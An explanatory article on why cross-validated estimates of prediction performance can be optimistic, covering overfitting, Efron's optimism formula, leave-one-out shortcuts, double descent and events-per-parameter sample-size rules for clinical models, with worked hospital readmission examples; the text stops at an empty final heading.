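# Optimism in cross-validated estimates of predictive performance: how it arises when models overfit, and how to detect it

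## What does cross-validation measure, and what counts as optimism?

Cross-validation estimates how well a prediction model will perform on cases outside the data used to fit it. An analyst holds back part of the data, fits the model to the rest, and scores its predictions on the part held back, then repeats this with the other parts until every case has been used for testing once. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, trace the idea to a 1931 psychology paper by Larson, who noticed that training and scoring a method on the same data gives too favourable a result. Stone, Allen and Geisser independently introduced the version that holds back one case at a time in 1974 and 1975.

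Cross-validated scores now serve as evidence in many fields, including medicine. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19 alone. An overly high score can make a poor model look ready to use on patients.

### Models, loss and overfitting

Suppose a hospital has records on 100 patients, 30 of whom were readmitted as emergencies within a year. An analyst wants to predict a patient's risk of emergency readmission from age, blood pressure and number of earlier admissions. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, multiplies each predictor by a coefficient, adds the products to a constant, and converts the sum (the log-odds) into a probability. The constant and the three coefficients are the model's parameters, which the fitting step computes from the data. Tuning settings,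 or hyper-parameters, such as how strongly to shrink the coefficients towards zero, are chosen outside the fitting step. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, describe this as two nested loops, in which the outer loop adjusts the settings and the inner loop fits the parameters for each setting tried. The modelling procedure is everything the analyst does to the data to produce the final model: cleaning, choosing predictors, tuning and fitting.

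A loss function assigns a number to each prediction's error. With squared loss, a predicted risk of 0.8 has a loss of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the patient comes back and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if not. The average over patients is the Brier score. A cruder loss is 1 for a wrong yes-or-no prediction and 0 for a right one, and its average is the error rate. Lower losses and error rates are better, so an optimistic error rate is too low, while an optimistic accuracy is too high.

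Overfitting occurs when the fitted parameters reflect chance patterns in these 100 patients. If the few patients over 85 happened to stay well, a flexible model will assign low risk to everyone over 85, and so underestimate the risk for new patients of that age.

### K-fold cross-validation step by step

With K = 10 and the 100 hospital patients, the method runs as follows.

1. The analyst shuffles the patients and deals them into ten groups of ten, called folds. It helps to stratify, so that each fold gets three of the 30 patients who came back.
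2. The analyst sets fold 1 aside and runs the whole modelling procedure on the other 90 patients.
3. The resulting temporary model predicts the ten patients in fold 1, and the analyst records the loss on each.
4. The analyst repeats this with fold 2 set aside, then fold 3, and so on, which gives ten temporary models and one held-out prediction for each patient.
5. The average of the 100 losses is the cross-validated estimate.

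In symbols, write $\hat f^{(-k(i))}$ for the model fitted without the fold that contains patient $i$, and $\ell$ for the loss. The estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_{CV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(\hat f^{(-k(i))}(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The analyst then discards the ten temporary models and fits the final one to all 100 patients. The cross-validated estimate comes entirely from the temporary models. It applies to the final model only because the same procedure produced them all, so step 2 must repeat every part of that procedure. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a step-by-step guide for medical researchers, explicitly includes variable selection among the steps that validation must repeat.

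Leave-one-out cross-validation sets K to the number of patients, here 100, so each fold holds one patient and each of the 100 models is fitted to the other 99. Repeated K-fold keeps K at a modest value but reshuffles the patients and reruns the whole cycle, perhaps twenty times, then averages the results. Collins and colleagues give 5 or 10 as the usual K and expect repetition to improve on a single run. Repetition removes the luck of one particular shuffle. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, point out that it adds no new patients, so the result still depends on which 100 patients were drawn.

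### Two measures beyond the loss

Medical papers usually report a model's C-statistic. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the share of pairs, each made up of one person with the event and one without, in which the person with the event has the higher predicted risk. The hospital data contain 30 × 70 = 2,100 such pairs, so a C-statistic of 0.75 means the model orders 1,575 of them correctly. Coin-tossing would score 0.5 and perfect ordering would score 1. For a yes-or-no outcome, the C-statistic equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC).

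The C-statistic depends only on the order of the predictions, so a model can rank patients well and still give them badly wrong risks. The calibration slope can detect one form of this error. It is the slope from a logistic regression of the actual outcomes on the log-odds of the predicted risks, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, which is the typical sign of overfitting. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* gives the example of a model for death within 30 days of a heart attack that had a C-statistic of 0.81 in new patients but a slope of only 0.72. If the intercept is zero, a slope of 0.72 means that patients with a predicted risk of 90% have the event about 83% of the time, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have it about 17% of the time.

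### Apparent score, cross-validated score, score on new data

Apparent performance is a model's score on the data used to fit it. It is nearly always too good, because fitting makes that score as good as possible. The cross-validated score is computed on the held-out folds. Performance on new data is the model's score on fresh cases from the same population. This is the score that matters, but it isn't available when the model is being developed. Optimism is the amount by which an estimate exceeds performance on new data. The apparent and cross-validated scores are both estimates, so any statement about optimism needs to specify which one it refers to.

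Collins and colleagues tested how sample size affects apparent scores. They used data from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients, 3,089 of whom died within 28 days, and fitted models with four clinical predictors and ten columns of pure noise. A model fitted to all the patients had a C-statistic of 0.815. They then drew 500 samples at each of several sizes between 200 and 10,000 patients and refitted the model in each. In small samples, the apparent C-statistic ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and averaged well above 0.815; in very large samples, the excess was negligible. A model fitted to 200 patients will usually score below 0.815 on new patients, so its optimism is usually larger than the gap between its apparent score and 0.815.

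Comparing all three scores requires a simulation, where the truth is known. In *Cross-Audit Projection for Model Risk Prediction*, Huang (2026) generated 1,000 datasets per setting and trained a linear classifier to separate two equally large classes. The error rate weighted a missed case three times as heavily as a false alarm, and by this measure the best possible linear classifier has an error of about 17%. In one version the classifier had three informative features, and in another Huang added three uninformative ones. The table gives the average distance from the fitted classifier's true error, in percentage points.

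| Features | Cases per class | Apparent error minus true error | Ten-fold error minus true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 informative | 100 | −3.8 | +0.1 |
| 3 informative | 500 | −1.4 | +0.1 |
| 3 informative, 3 noise | 100 | −5.9 | 0.0 |
| 3 informative, 3 noise | 500 | −2.1 | +0.1 |

The noise features let the classifier overfit more, and the apparent error became more optimistic, by about two points in the smaller datasets. The cross-validated error stayed close to the true error. Both results are averages, so overestimates and underestimates cancel out. With 100 cases per class, the average absolute difference between the ten-fold cross-validated error and the true error was 2.3 points with three features and 2.5 points with six.

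With real data, we can compute the apparent error and the cross-validated error, but not the true error. Huang also fitted the classifier to blood measurements, age and body-mass index from 116 women, 64 of whom had breast cancer. The apparent error was 0.148 and the ten-fold error was 0.233. The gap of 8.5 percentage points is a strong sign that the apparent error is too low, but it is not evidence about whether the ten-fold error is also too low.

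"Performance on new data" is also ambiguous because it can mean the performance of this fitted model or the average performance of the models that the same procedure would produce from many samples of the same size. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) proved in *Cross-validation* that for ordinary least-squares regression, under the textbook assumptions, cross-validation estimates the average. Given the predictor values, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the fitted model's own error. If an unlucky sample produces unusually bad coefficients, the cross-validated score does not reflect it. Optimism in cross-validation is therefore defined by averages over many samples, and a single score that is high by chance is a separate problem.

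### Why a fixed procedure scores slightly too low

When the analyst settles a procedure in advance and repeats all of it within every fold, the patients in a held-out fold have no influence on the model that predicts their outcomes, so they are equivalent to new patients. Arlot and Celisse conclude that the expected cross-validated error equals the expected error of the procedure when it is applied to only the training part of the data. In the hospital example, that part contains 90 patients, while the final model is trained on 100. More data usually means lower error, so the estimate is slightly pessimistic.

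The size of the effect is easy to work out for least-squares regression, where the error due to estimating the parameters is roughly $\sigma^2 D/n$. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $D$ the number of parameters and $n$ the number of cases used for fitting. If $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $D = 10$, this error is 0.100 with all 100 cases, 0.101 with the 99 used in leave-one-out, 0.111 with the 90 used in ten-fold cross-validation and 0.125 with the 80 used in five-fold. The total error is about 1.1, so ten-fold cross-validation overstates it by around 1%. Cawley and Talbot accordingly describe K-fold as having a "slightly pessimistic bias" and leave-one-out as almost unbiased.

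By the same formula, doubling the parameters to 20 doubles the ten-fold pessimism from 0.011 to 0.022. A procedure that overfits more would improve more with the ten missing cases so, counterintuitively, overfitting makes the cross-validated score of a fixed procedure more pessimistic.

For some methods, though, extra data do not always help, so the bias is not guaranteed to be pessimistic. Arlot and Celisse give the example of the one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns each new case the outcome of the most similar case on record.

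### An overfitted model can have an honest score

The same classifier shows that a model can overfit severely without its cross-validated error being optimistic on average. Suppose the outcome of each of the 100 patients is a fair coin toss, unrelated to anything in the records. Each patient's nearest neighbour in the full data is that same patient, so the apparent error is zero, while the error on new patients is 50%. The expected cross-validated error is also exactly 50%, because the prediction for each held-out patient is the result of another patient's coin toss.

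Overfitting therefore widens the gap between the apparent and cross-validated scores, but leaves the cross-validated score unbiased or slightly pessimistic. This assumes that the held-out patients had no influence on the model that predicts them, and that the analyst reports the score whatever it turns out to be. Optimism arises when either assumption fails, which commonly happens in three ways.

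Selection is the most familiar source of optimism. *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (2026) distinguishes using cross-validation to estimate the error of a model chosen independently from using it to pick the best of several candidates. When the same fold scores do both jobs, the winner's score is too good because the winner was chosen partly for its luck on those folds. Leakage happens when information about the held-out cases gets into the fitting, for example when the analyst screens predictors on all 100 patients before making the folds or, as Baygin and colleagues also warn, when records from one patient fall on both sides of a split. Selective reporting makes a score optimistic even if every run was sound. It happens when an analyst reshuffles the patients, or tries several values of K, until the result looks good, and then publishes only that result.

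## Why do training and cross-validated scores separate as parameters are added?

Adding a predictor to a least-squares model never raises its training error, because the fit can always set the new coefficient to zero. Error on new patients can rise, and on average it does when the predictor is noise. The training and cross-validated scores therefore move apart as we add predictors. For squared loss, we can calculate the size of the gap.

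### How an outcome pulls its own prediction

Suppose the hospital analyst now wants to predict a number, such as each patient's blood pressure in a year. Patient $i$'s outcome is $y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$, where $f(x_i)$ is the average outcome for people with those predictor values and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The fitted model predicts $\hat y_i$. According to *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021), Efron used the word "optimism" in 1986 for the downward bias of the apparent error. Efron's version compares the apparent error with the error on a second, independent set of outcomes $y_i^*$ for the same patients, with the same predictor values.

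To find the difference for one patient, expand the squares in $(y_i^* - \hat y_i)^2$ and $(y_i - \hat y_i)^2$. The two outcomes have the same distribution, so $y_i^{*2}$ and $y_i^2$ have the same expected value, and $\hat y_i^2$ appears in both expansions. Only the cross terms remain:

$$E(y_i^* - \hat y_i)^2 - E(y_i - \hat y_i)^2 = 2E(y_i \hat y_i) - 2E(y_i^* \hat y_i) = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_i, y_i).$$

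The last step works because the second outcome had no part in the fitting and is independent of the prediction. Averaging over all patients gives Efron's formula:

$$\text{optimism} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_i, y_i).$$

Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) point out in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* that the formula holds for any fitting method. The covariance is positive when a patient whose blood pressure was high by chance gets a higher prediction because of it. Fitting moves each prediction towards the patient's measured outcome, so the prediction lies closer to that outcome than it would to a second measurement on the same patient.

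The simplest model has one parameter and predicts the average of the 100 outcomes for everyone. If one patient's outcome goes up by 10 units, that patient's prediction goes up by 0.1. The covariance between each outcome and its prediction is therefore $\sigma^2/100$, the 100 covariances add up to $\sigma^2$, and the optimism is $2\sigma^2/100$. For least squares with $p$ parameters, the predictions are $\hat y = Hy$, where $H = X(X^TX)^{-1}X^T$ and $X$ is the table of predictor values. Each covariance is $\sigma^2$ times a diagonal entry of $H$, and those entries add up to $p$, so the optimism is $2p\sigma^2/n$ whether or not the predictors are useful.

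### Effective degrees of freedom

Dividing the sum of the covariances by $\sigma^2$ gives a model's effective degrees of freedom. For least squares, this is the number of parameters. For other methods, it is the number of least-squares parameters that would produce the same optimism. If a model predicts each patient's outcome by averaging the outcomes of the five most similar patients, including that patient, each outcome has a weight of 1/5 in its own prediction. With 100 patients, the model has 20 effective degrees of freedom.

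Penalties reduce a model's effective degrees of freedom. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, which shrinks them towards zero and reduces each outcome's influence on the fit. The lasso penalises the coefficients' absolute values and sets some coefficients to exactly zero. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017) report in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* that, with normally distributed noise, the lasso's degrees of freedom equal the expected number of non-zero coefficients.

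Searching for predictors increases the effective degrees of freedom. *Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search* (2025) notes that if the analyst uses the outcomes to choose a model's size, the degrees of freedom must also account for that choice. For example, suppose the outcome is pure noise and the analyst keeps the best of 20 uncorrelated predictors. The final model has one coefficient, but its effective degrees of freedom are the expected maximum of 20 squared standard normal variables, about 4.9.

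### Least squares with 100 patients

Efron's formula applies to new outcomes at the same predictor values, but a hospital needs predictions for new patients, whose predictor values also differ. Some of them will have unusual combinations of age and blood pressure, where small errors in the coefficients cause larger errors in the predictions. Rosset and Tibshirani proved that for least squares, the expected error at new predictor values is never smaller than at the original ones.

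The size of the difference is known exactly when the predictors are Gaussian and the linear model is correct. With no intercept, the three expected errors are

$$\text{apparent: } \sigma^2\Big(1 - \frac{p}{n}\Big), \qquad \text{same predictor values: } \sigma^2\Big(1 + \frac{p}{n}\Big), \qquad \text{new patients: } \sigma^2\Big(1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\Big).$$

The last formula gives the expected cross-validated error if $n$ is replaced by the number of cases in each training portion. The table sets $n = 100$, so that number is 90 for ten-fold and 99 for leave-one-out. It also sets $\sigma^2 = 1$, so a perfect model would score 1.

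| Parameters | Apparent error | New outcomes, same predictor values | New patients | Leave-one-out | Ten-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.26 | 1.29 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.02 | 2.04 | 2.28 |

As parameters are added, the apparent (training) error falls and the error on new patients rises. The cross-validated errors also rise, and are slightly too high throughout. The excess in the ten-fold estimate grows from 0.01 with five parameters to 0.26 with 50, because leaving out ten cases matters more when there are only two cases per parameter.

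Simulations agree with the formula for new patients. Shinkyu (2026), in *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression*, fitted least squares to 100 cases with a noise variance of 1. The average error on new cases was 1.25 with 20 predictors, 2.00 with 50, and 11.7 with 90, close to the theoretical 11.0. The error can be larger when predictors are heavy-tailed. In Rosset and Tibshirani's simulations with 100 cases and 50 such predictors, the extra error at new predictor values was well above the value from the Gaussian formula.

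The table also shows the limits of correcting the apparent error by formula. Mallows' Cp, a criterion from 1973, adds $2p\sigma^2/n$ to the apparent error. With 50 parameters this gives 0.50 + 1.00 = 1.50, which is right for new outcomes at the old predictor values but still much too low for new patients. Cross-validation avoids this problem because the held-out patients bring their own predictor values. (The bootstrap estimates the optimism by resampling instead.)

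### A wider gap can come with a better model

In the table, the gap between the apparent and ten-fold errors is 0.11 with five parameters, 0.49 with 20 and 1.78 with 50. The loss of predictive accuracy, measured as the amount by which the error on new patients exceeds 1, is only 0.05, 0.25 and 1.02. In the smaller models, roughly half of the gap comes from the apparent error falling below 1, which does not make predictions worse.

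The gap is even less informative when the extra predictors are useful. Suppose the 20-parameter model is correct, and that leaving out 15 of its predictors adds 0.5 to the noise variance of the five-parameter model. The five-parameter model's errors are then all 1.5 times as large, at 1.43 for apparent error, 1.58 on new patients and 1.59 in ten-fold cross-validation. The 20-parameter model has a much wider gap but an error of only 1.25 on new patients, so choosing the model with the smaller gap would mean choosing the worse one. The ten-fold errors, 1.59 and 1.29, rank the models correctly.

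All of these results depend on the ratio of cases to parameters. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual counterpart is events per parameter, and the exact formulas no longer apply. Huang found that for linear classifiers fitted by minimising the error rate directly, the optimism of the apparent error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/3}$. Five times as many cases should therefore divide the optimism by about 2.9, compared with five in least squares, where the optimism is $2p\sigma^2/n$.

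Huang also found that, with one feature and 100 cases per class, ten-fold estimates of a classifier's false-alarm and missed-case rates were less optimistic than the apparent rates but typically further from the true rates. Both rates depend heavily on the classifier's threshold, which varies between the fold models and the final model. Small shifts in the threshold move the two rates in opposite directions but hardly affect the overall error rate, which is nearly flat around the best threshold.

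### The leave-one-out shortcut

For least squares, leave-one-out cross-validation can be computed from a single fit instead of a separate fit for every patient. The calculation uses each patient's leverage, $h_{ii}$, which is how much the patient's prediction changes when their outcome changes by one unit. The leverages are the diagonal entries of $H$ that appeared in the optimism formula.

Remove patient $i$, refit the model, and call its prediction for that patient $\hat y_i^{(-i)}$. Now put the patient back with an invented outcome equal to this prediction. The invented point already lies on the fitted surface, so refitting changes nothing. Finally, replace the invented outcome with the real one. The outcome has moved by $y_i - \hat y_i^{(-i)}$, so the prediction moves by $h_{ii}$ times that amount. Rearranging gives

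$$y_i - \hat y_i^{(-i)} = \frac{y_i - \hat y_i}{1 - h_{ii}}.$$

The held-out residual is the ordinary residual divided by one minus the leverage. The sum of the squared held-out residuals is called the PRESS statistic. According to *Bayes beats Cross Validation* (2023), computing it for ridge regression takes about as long as fitting the model once.

Leverages add up to $p$, so with 20 parameters and 100 patients the average leverage is 0.2, and a typical residual grows by a quarter when the patient is held out. Patients with unusual predictor values have higher leverage. Suppose one patient has a leverage of 0.9 and a residual of 0.3. The model seems to fit this patient well, but the residual is small because the patient's own outcome pulled the fitted surface almost all the way to it. The held-out residual is $0.3/(1 - 0.9) = 3$. The patient therefore contributes $0.3^2/100 = 0.0009$ to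 the apparent error and $3^2/100 = 0.09$ to the leave-one-out error, a hundred times as much.

Leverage reaches its maximum of 1 when, for example, the model has a separate coefficient for a rare diagnosis and only one patient has it. The model then fits that patient perfectly, but the coefficient can't be estimated without that patient, and the shortcut formula gives 0/0.

Generalised cross-validation simplifies the calculation by replacing every leverage with the average, $p/n$. For least squares, this means dividing the apparent error by $(1 - p/n)^2$. Doing this to the expected apparent errors in the table gives 1.05, 1.25 and 2.00, which are very close to the errors on new patients.

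### More parameters than cases

When there are at least as many parameters as cases, least squares can usually fit every outcome exactly, noise included. Such a model interpolates the data, and its apparent error is zero. With more parameters than cases, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit perfectly. A common choice is the minimum-norm solution, the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) explain in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that gradient descent, which improves the coefficients in small steps, reaches this solution if it starts from zero.

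The table below gives the error on new cases in Shinkyu's simulations, again with 100 cases and a noise variance of 1. Predicting zero for every case would give an error of 11.

| Predictors | Minimum-norm least squares | Ridge, penalty chosen by leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 1.37 |
| 90 | 11.67 | 1.41 |
| 110 | 11.05 | 1.50 |
| 200 | 2.09 | 1.37 |
| 1,000 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
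| 3,000 | 1.12 | 1.12 |

Without a penalty, the error climbs to a peak near 100 predictors and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) credits the name to Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal, but *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces the pattern through earlier work on linear classifiers, including curves that Duin obtained on real data.

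The gap between apparent error and error on new cases is useless as a measure of harm here. The models with 10 and 3,000 predictors do equally well on new cases, but the gap is about five times as wide for the larger model, because its apparent error is zero while the smaller model's expected apparent error is 0.90.

Hastie and colleagues' formula for independent predictors helps explain the second fall. Let $r^2$ be the sum of the squared true coefficients. For large samples with $p > n$, the error on new cases is approximately

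$$\sigma^2 + r^2\Big(1 - \frac{n}{p}\Big) + \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n}.$$

The last term comes from fitting the noise. It is very large when $p$ is just above $n$, because the few solutions that pass through every point have huge coefficients. With more predictors, the minimum-norm solution can spread the fit over many small coefficients, so the noise adds less error. The middle term comes from signal that the data don't determine, and it grows with $p$.

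Whether adding predictors helps overall depends on the signal. In Shinkyu's simulations, the predictors were correlated and all had the same true coefficient, so each new one carried information about the same underlying quantity. For independent predictors with the same total signal ($r^2 = 10$), the formula gives an error that falls after the peak to a minimum of about 6.3 near 146 predictors, then rises to 10.7 with 3,000. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading double descent as a rule that larger models always do better.

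Models that fit the training data perfectly can also differ in how well they predict new data. *How abundant are good interpolators?* (2026) calculates what fraction of these perfect fits reach a given level of performance on new data, and attributes good performance to the particular solution that an algorithm finds. Neither the apparent error nor the effective degrees of freedom can separate good solutions from bad ones, because both are the same for every perfect fit. If $\hat y_i = y_i$ for every case, the apparent error is zero and each covariance equals $\sigma^2$, so the model has $n$ degrees of freedom.

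Patil and colleagues proposed a version of degrees of freedom that distinguishes these models. They match a model to the least-squares model with the same optimism on cases with new predictor values. Applied to Shinkyu's average errors, this measure gives about 90 degrees of freedom for the model with 110 predictors, 59 for the one with 200 and 41 for the one with 3,000, so the largest model is the simplest by this measure.

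### Does cross-validation still work there?

It may seem impossible to correct an apparent error of zero. In the leave-one-out shortcut, every residual is zero and every leverage is 1. Hastie and colleagues solved this by adding a small ridge penalty and letting it shrink to nothing, which gives the held-out residual as

$$y_i - \hat y_i^{(-i)} = \frac{[(XX^T)^{-1}y]_i}{[(XX^T)^{-1}]_{ii}}.$$

The matrix $XX^T$ contains the similarity between each pair of cases. Suppose two patients have predictor vectors of length 1 and similarity $c$. The formula gives a leave-one-out error of $y_1 - c\,y_2$ for the first patient, which is correct because a minimum-norm model fitted to the second patient alone would predict $c\,y_2$ for the first. Although the model fitted to both patients has no training error, its leave-one-out error can still be calculated from the outcomes and similarities.

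Hastie and colleagues proved that the leave-one-out error of ridge regression converges to its error on new data as $n$ and $p$ grow in proportion, assuming independent predictors, randomly drawn coefficients and a positive penalty. *Uniform Consistency of Cross-Validation Estimators for High-Dimensional Ridge Regression* (Patil, Wei and colleagues, 2021) extended this result to correlated predictors, fixed coefficients and a penalty of zero, which includes interpolating models. The proof still requires independent cases, a correct linear model and a total signal that stays bounded. In an illustration with 6,000 cases and 12,000 predictors, the leave-one-out error stayed very close to the true error at every penalty. Shinkyu extended the result to models that are slightly wrong, provided the error from assuming linearity vanishes as the sample grows.

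These theorems concern large samples, but the ridge column in the table suggests that leave-one-out is already useful with 100 cases. With 200 predictors, the penalty it chose gave an error of 1.37, compared with 1.34 for the best possible penalty. The peak near 100 predictors also disappeared.

Hastie and colleagues expected their results to carry over to gradient descent stopped before it reaches a perfect fit, which is another way to limit overfitting. Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024), in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent*, confirmed this for leave-one-out cross-validation but proved that generalised cross-validation generally converges to the wrong value.

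Many other methods have no exact shortcut for leave-one-out, so researchers have developed approximations. Two recent papers extend the theory of these approximations. *On the Accuracy of Approximate Leave-One-Out with Blockwise Nonsmooth Regularization in High-dimensions* (2026) contains a proof that an AI system built on Gemini 4 found and the human authors verified. *Simultaneous analysis of approximate leave-one-out cross-validation and mean-field inference II* (2026) treats general convex penalties and includes proofs in the proof checker Lean.

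Bates and colleagues note that if $p$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the number of folds stays fixed, as in five-fold or ten-fold cross-validation, the bias settles at a non-zero constant. With half as many parameters as cases, the least-squares error on new data approaches 2.00 as the sample grows, but the ten-fold estimate approaches 2.25. Using more folds reduces the bias.

Just past the peak, cross-validation can become optimistic instead of slightly pessimistic, as it usually is. With 100 cases, 110 independent predictors, no penalty and $r^2 = \sigma^2 = 1$, Hastie and colleagues' formula gives the final model an error of about 11.1. Each ten-fold model trains on only 90 cases, which puts it further from the point where parameters and cases are equal, and its error is about 5.7. Ten-fold cross-validation is then optimistic by a factor of almost two, even though the procedure was fixed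 in advance and no information leaked. Leave-one-out gives about 10.1, which is still too low but much closer. This optimism occurs because extra cases make an unpenalised model worse in this narrow range. A well-chosen ridge penalty removes the peak that causes it.

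## How many events per parameter does a prediction model need?

For yes-or-no outcomes, medical researchers measure sample size in events per parameter (EPP), the number of people who had the outcome divided by the number of parameters the analyst considered. Older papers call it events per variable (EPV). The hospital data contain 30 readmissions and three predictors, so the EPP is 10, which many researchers long treated as enough. Newer methods calculate the required sample size rather than using this threshold. For the hospital, the minimum is 323 patients instead of 100.

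### Why events matter more than cases

Suppose half of the hospital's patients live alone, and that living alone has no effect on readmission. The analyst estimates the effect as a log odds ratio. The variance of this estimate is roughly the sum of the reciprocals of four counts, which are the numbers of patients readmitted and not readmitted in each half. With 15 readmitted and 35 not readmitted in each half, the standard error is $\sqrt{2/15 + 2/35} = 0.44$. The table compares this with the standard errors for two larger hospitals.

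| Patients | Readmitted | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.14 |

Having a hundred times as many patients would hardly help if the number of readmissions stayed at 30, because the term 2/15 wouldn't change. Wang (2020) proved more generally, in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, that when events are rare, the error in the coefficients is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of events, however many observations there are. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) extends the result to models in which the log-odds are a non-linear function of the predictors.

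If more than half of the patients have the event, the numerator of the events-per-parameter ratio is the number of patients without it. With 70 readmissions among 100 patients, the numerator is 30.

Counting patients instead of events can leave a study far too small. *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss* set a target of ten patients per candidate variable and included 115 patients. Only 18 of them had the muscle loss the model was meant to predict, so a model with six predictors had three events per predictor. The researchers now treat that model as exploratory.

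### Every candidate parameter counts

In *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020) prefer "parameter" to "variable" because one variable often needs several coefficients. A variable with three categories needs two, and so does a simple curve for age. If the hospital analyst models age with such a curve and adds a three-category variable for the type of ward, the model has six parameters and the EPP falls from 10 to 5.

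Parameters that the analyst tries and then drops also count. An analyst with 30 events who compares 30 laboratory values with readmission and keeps the best three has an EPP of 1, not the 10 calculated from the published equation, because each of the 30 comparisons could produce a chance association. Counting every candidate in full can be too strict, though, since choosing the best of 20 noise predictors used only about 4.9 effective degrees of freedom.

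### Where the rule of 10 came from

The best-known source of the rule is *A Simulation Study of the Number of Events per Variable* (Peduzzi, Concato and colleagues, 1996). Peduzzi and colleagues started from a cardiac trial with 673 patients, 252 deaths and seven strong predictors of death, or 36 deaths per predictor. They fitted a logistic model to the whole trial and used it to generate 500 artificial samples at each of 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 deaths per predictor. They then compared the estimates from these samples with the known true coefficients. They found biased coefficients and unreliable confidence intervals below 10 events per variable, and no major problems at 10 or above.

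This was a test of coefficients in one trial with a death rate of 37%. Riley and colleagues point out that the simulations of the 1990s focused more on the bias and precision of coefficients than on the accuracy of predicted risks.

Later simulation studies reached different conclusions about the threshold. *Relaxing the rule of ten events per variable* (Vittinghoff and McCulloch, 2007) found many settings in which fewer than 10 events per variable were enough. *Performance of logistic regression modeling* (Courvoisier and colleagues, 2011) found substantial problems in many settings with more than 10. *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models* (Ogundimu, Altman and Collins, 2016) used more than two million patient records and found no simple relationship between adequate sample size and events per variable for survival models either.

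*No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) reports that only one of three earlier simulation studies supported a minimum of 10 events per variable. It traces much of the disagreement to separation, which occurs when the predictors perfectly divide the events from the non-events. If every readmitted patient had a blood pressure above 150 and nobody else did, a larger coefficient would always fit better, so the estimate would grow without limit. A few such samples can dominate the average of a simulation, and research teams had handled them differently.

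### The same EPP can give very different errors

The broadest test of the rule for prediction is by van Smeden, Moons and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size for binary logistic prediction models*. They generated 5,000 datasets in each of 4,032 scenarios, with 3 to 50 events per variable, 4 to 12 predictors, and event rates from 6% to 50%. They fitted nine kinds of logistic model to each dataset and tested them on large new samples. They then looked for a simple equation to predict the results. For ordinary logistic regression, the average absolute error in the predicted risks was close to

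$$\ln(\text{error}) = -0.48 - 0.53\ln n + 0.31\ln\phi + 0.48\ln p,$$

where $n$ is the number of patients, $\phi$ the event rate and $p$ the number of predictors. If EPP were all that mattered, $n$ and $\phi$ would have the same coefficient, because EPP is $n\phi/p$. In fact the two coefficients have opposite signs.

A model with eight predictors and 80 events has 10 events per parameter (EPP). At an event rate of 50%, 80 events require 160 patients, and the equation gives an average error of 9.2 percentage points. At an event rate of 6.25%, they require 1,280 patients, and the equation gives an error of 1.6 points. Across the nine kinds of model, events per variable (EPV) alone explained between 28.5% and 43.2% of the variation in the logarithm of the prediction error, whereas an equation with sample size, event rate and number of predictors explained at least 93.5%.

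However, the comparison makes EPV look somewhat worse than it is. When the event is rare, nearly all risks are close to zero, so there is less room for absolute error. Relative to the average risk, the error in the example is larger for the rarer outcome, at 26% against 18%. The three-factor equation also had a much smaller advantage for the calibration slope and the loss in C-statistic, where it explained between 19% and 70% of the variation and EPV alone explained between 18% and 63%. The simulations show that no single EPP guarantees accurate risks, but EPP is not much worse than the three-factor equation as a guide to overfitting.

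### Why logistic coefficients come out too large

Noise makes least-squares coefficients less precise without biasing them, but in logistic regression with few events it also pushes the coefficients away from zero. Chance differences make the events and non-events in the sample look easier to tell apart than they are, which inflates the coefficients. The inflation is most extreme under separation, when the predictors distinguish the sample's events from its non-events perfectly.

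Sur and Candès (2019), in *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression*, calculated the size of this effect when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of cases. The inflation then persists however large the sample becomes. On average, the fitted coefficients equal the true ones multiplied by a factor above 1, which depends on signal strength and the ratio of parameters to cases. In one of their examples, with five cases per parameter and about half of the cases being events, the factor is 1.5. This inflation alone would lower the calibration slope to about 0.67, and the scatter of the individual coefficients lowers it further. Above a certain ratio of parameters to cases, separation is almost certain and the estimates no longer exist.

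### Calculating a minimum sample size

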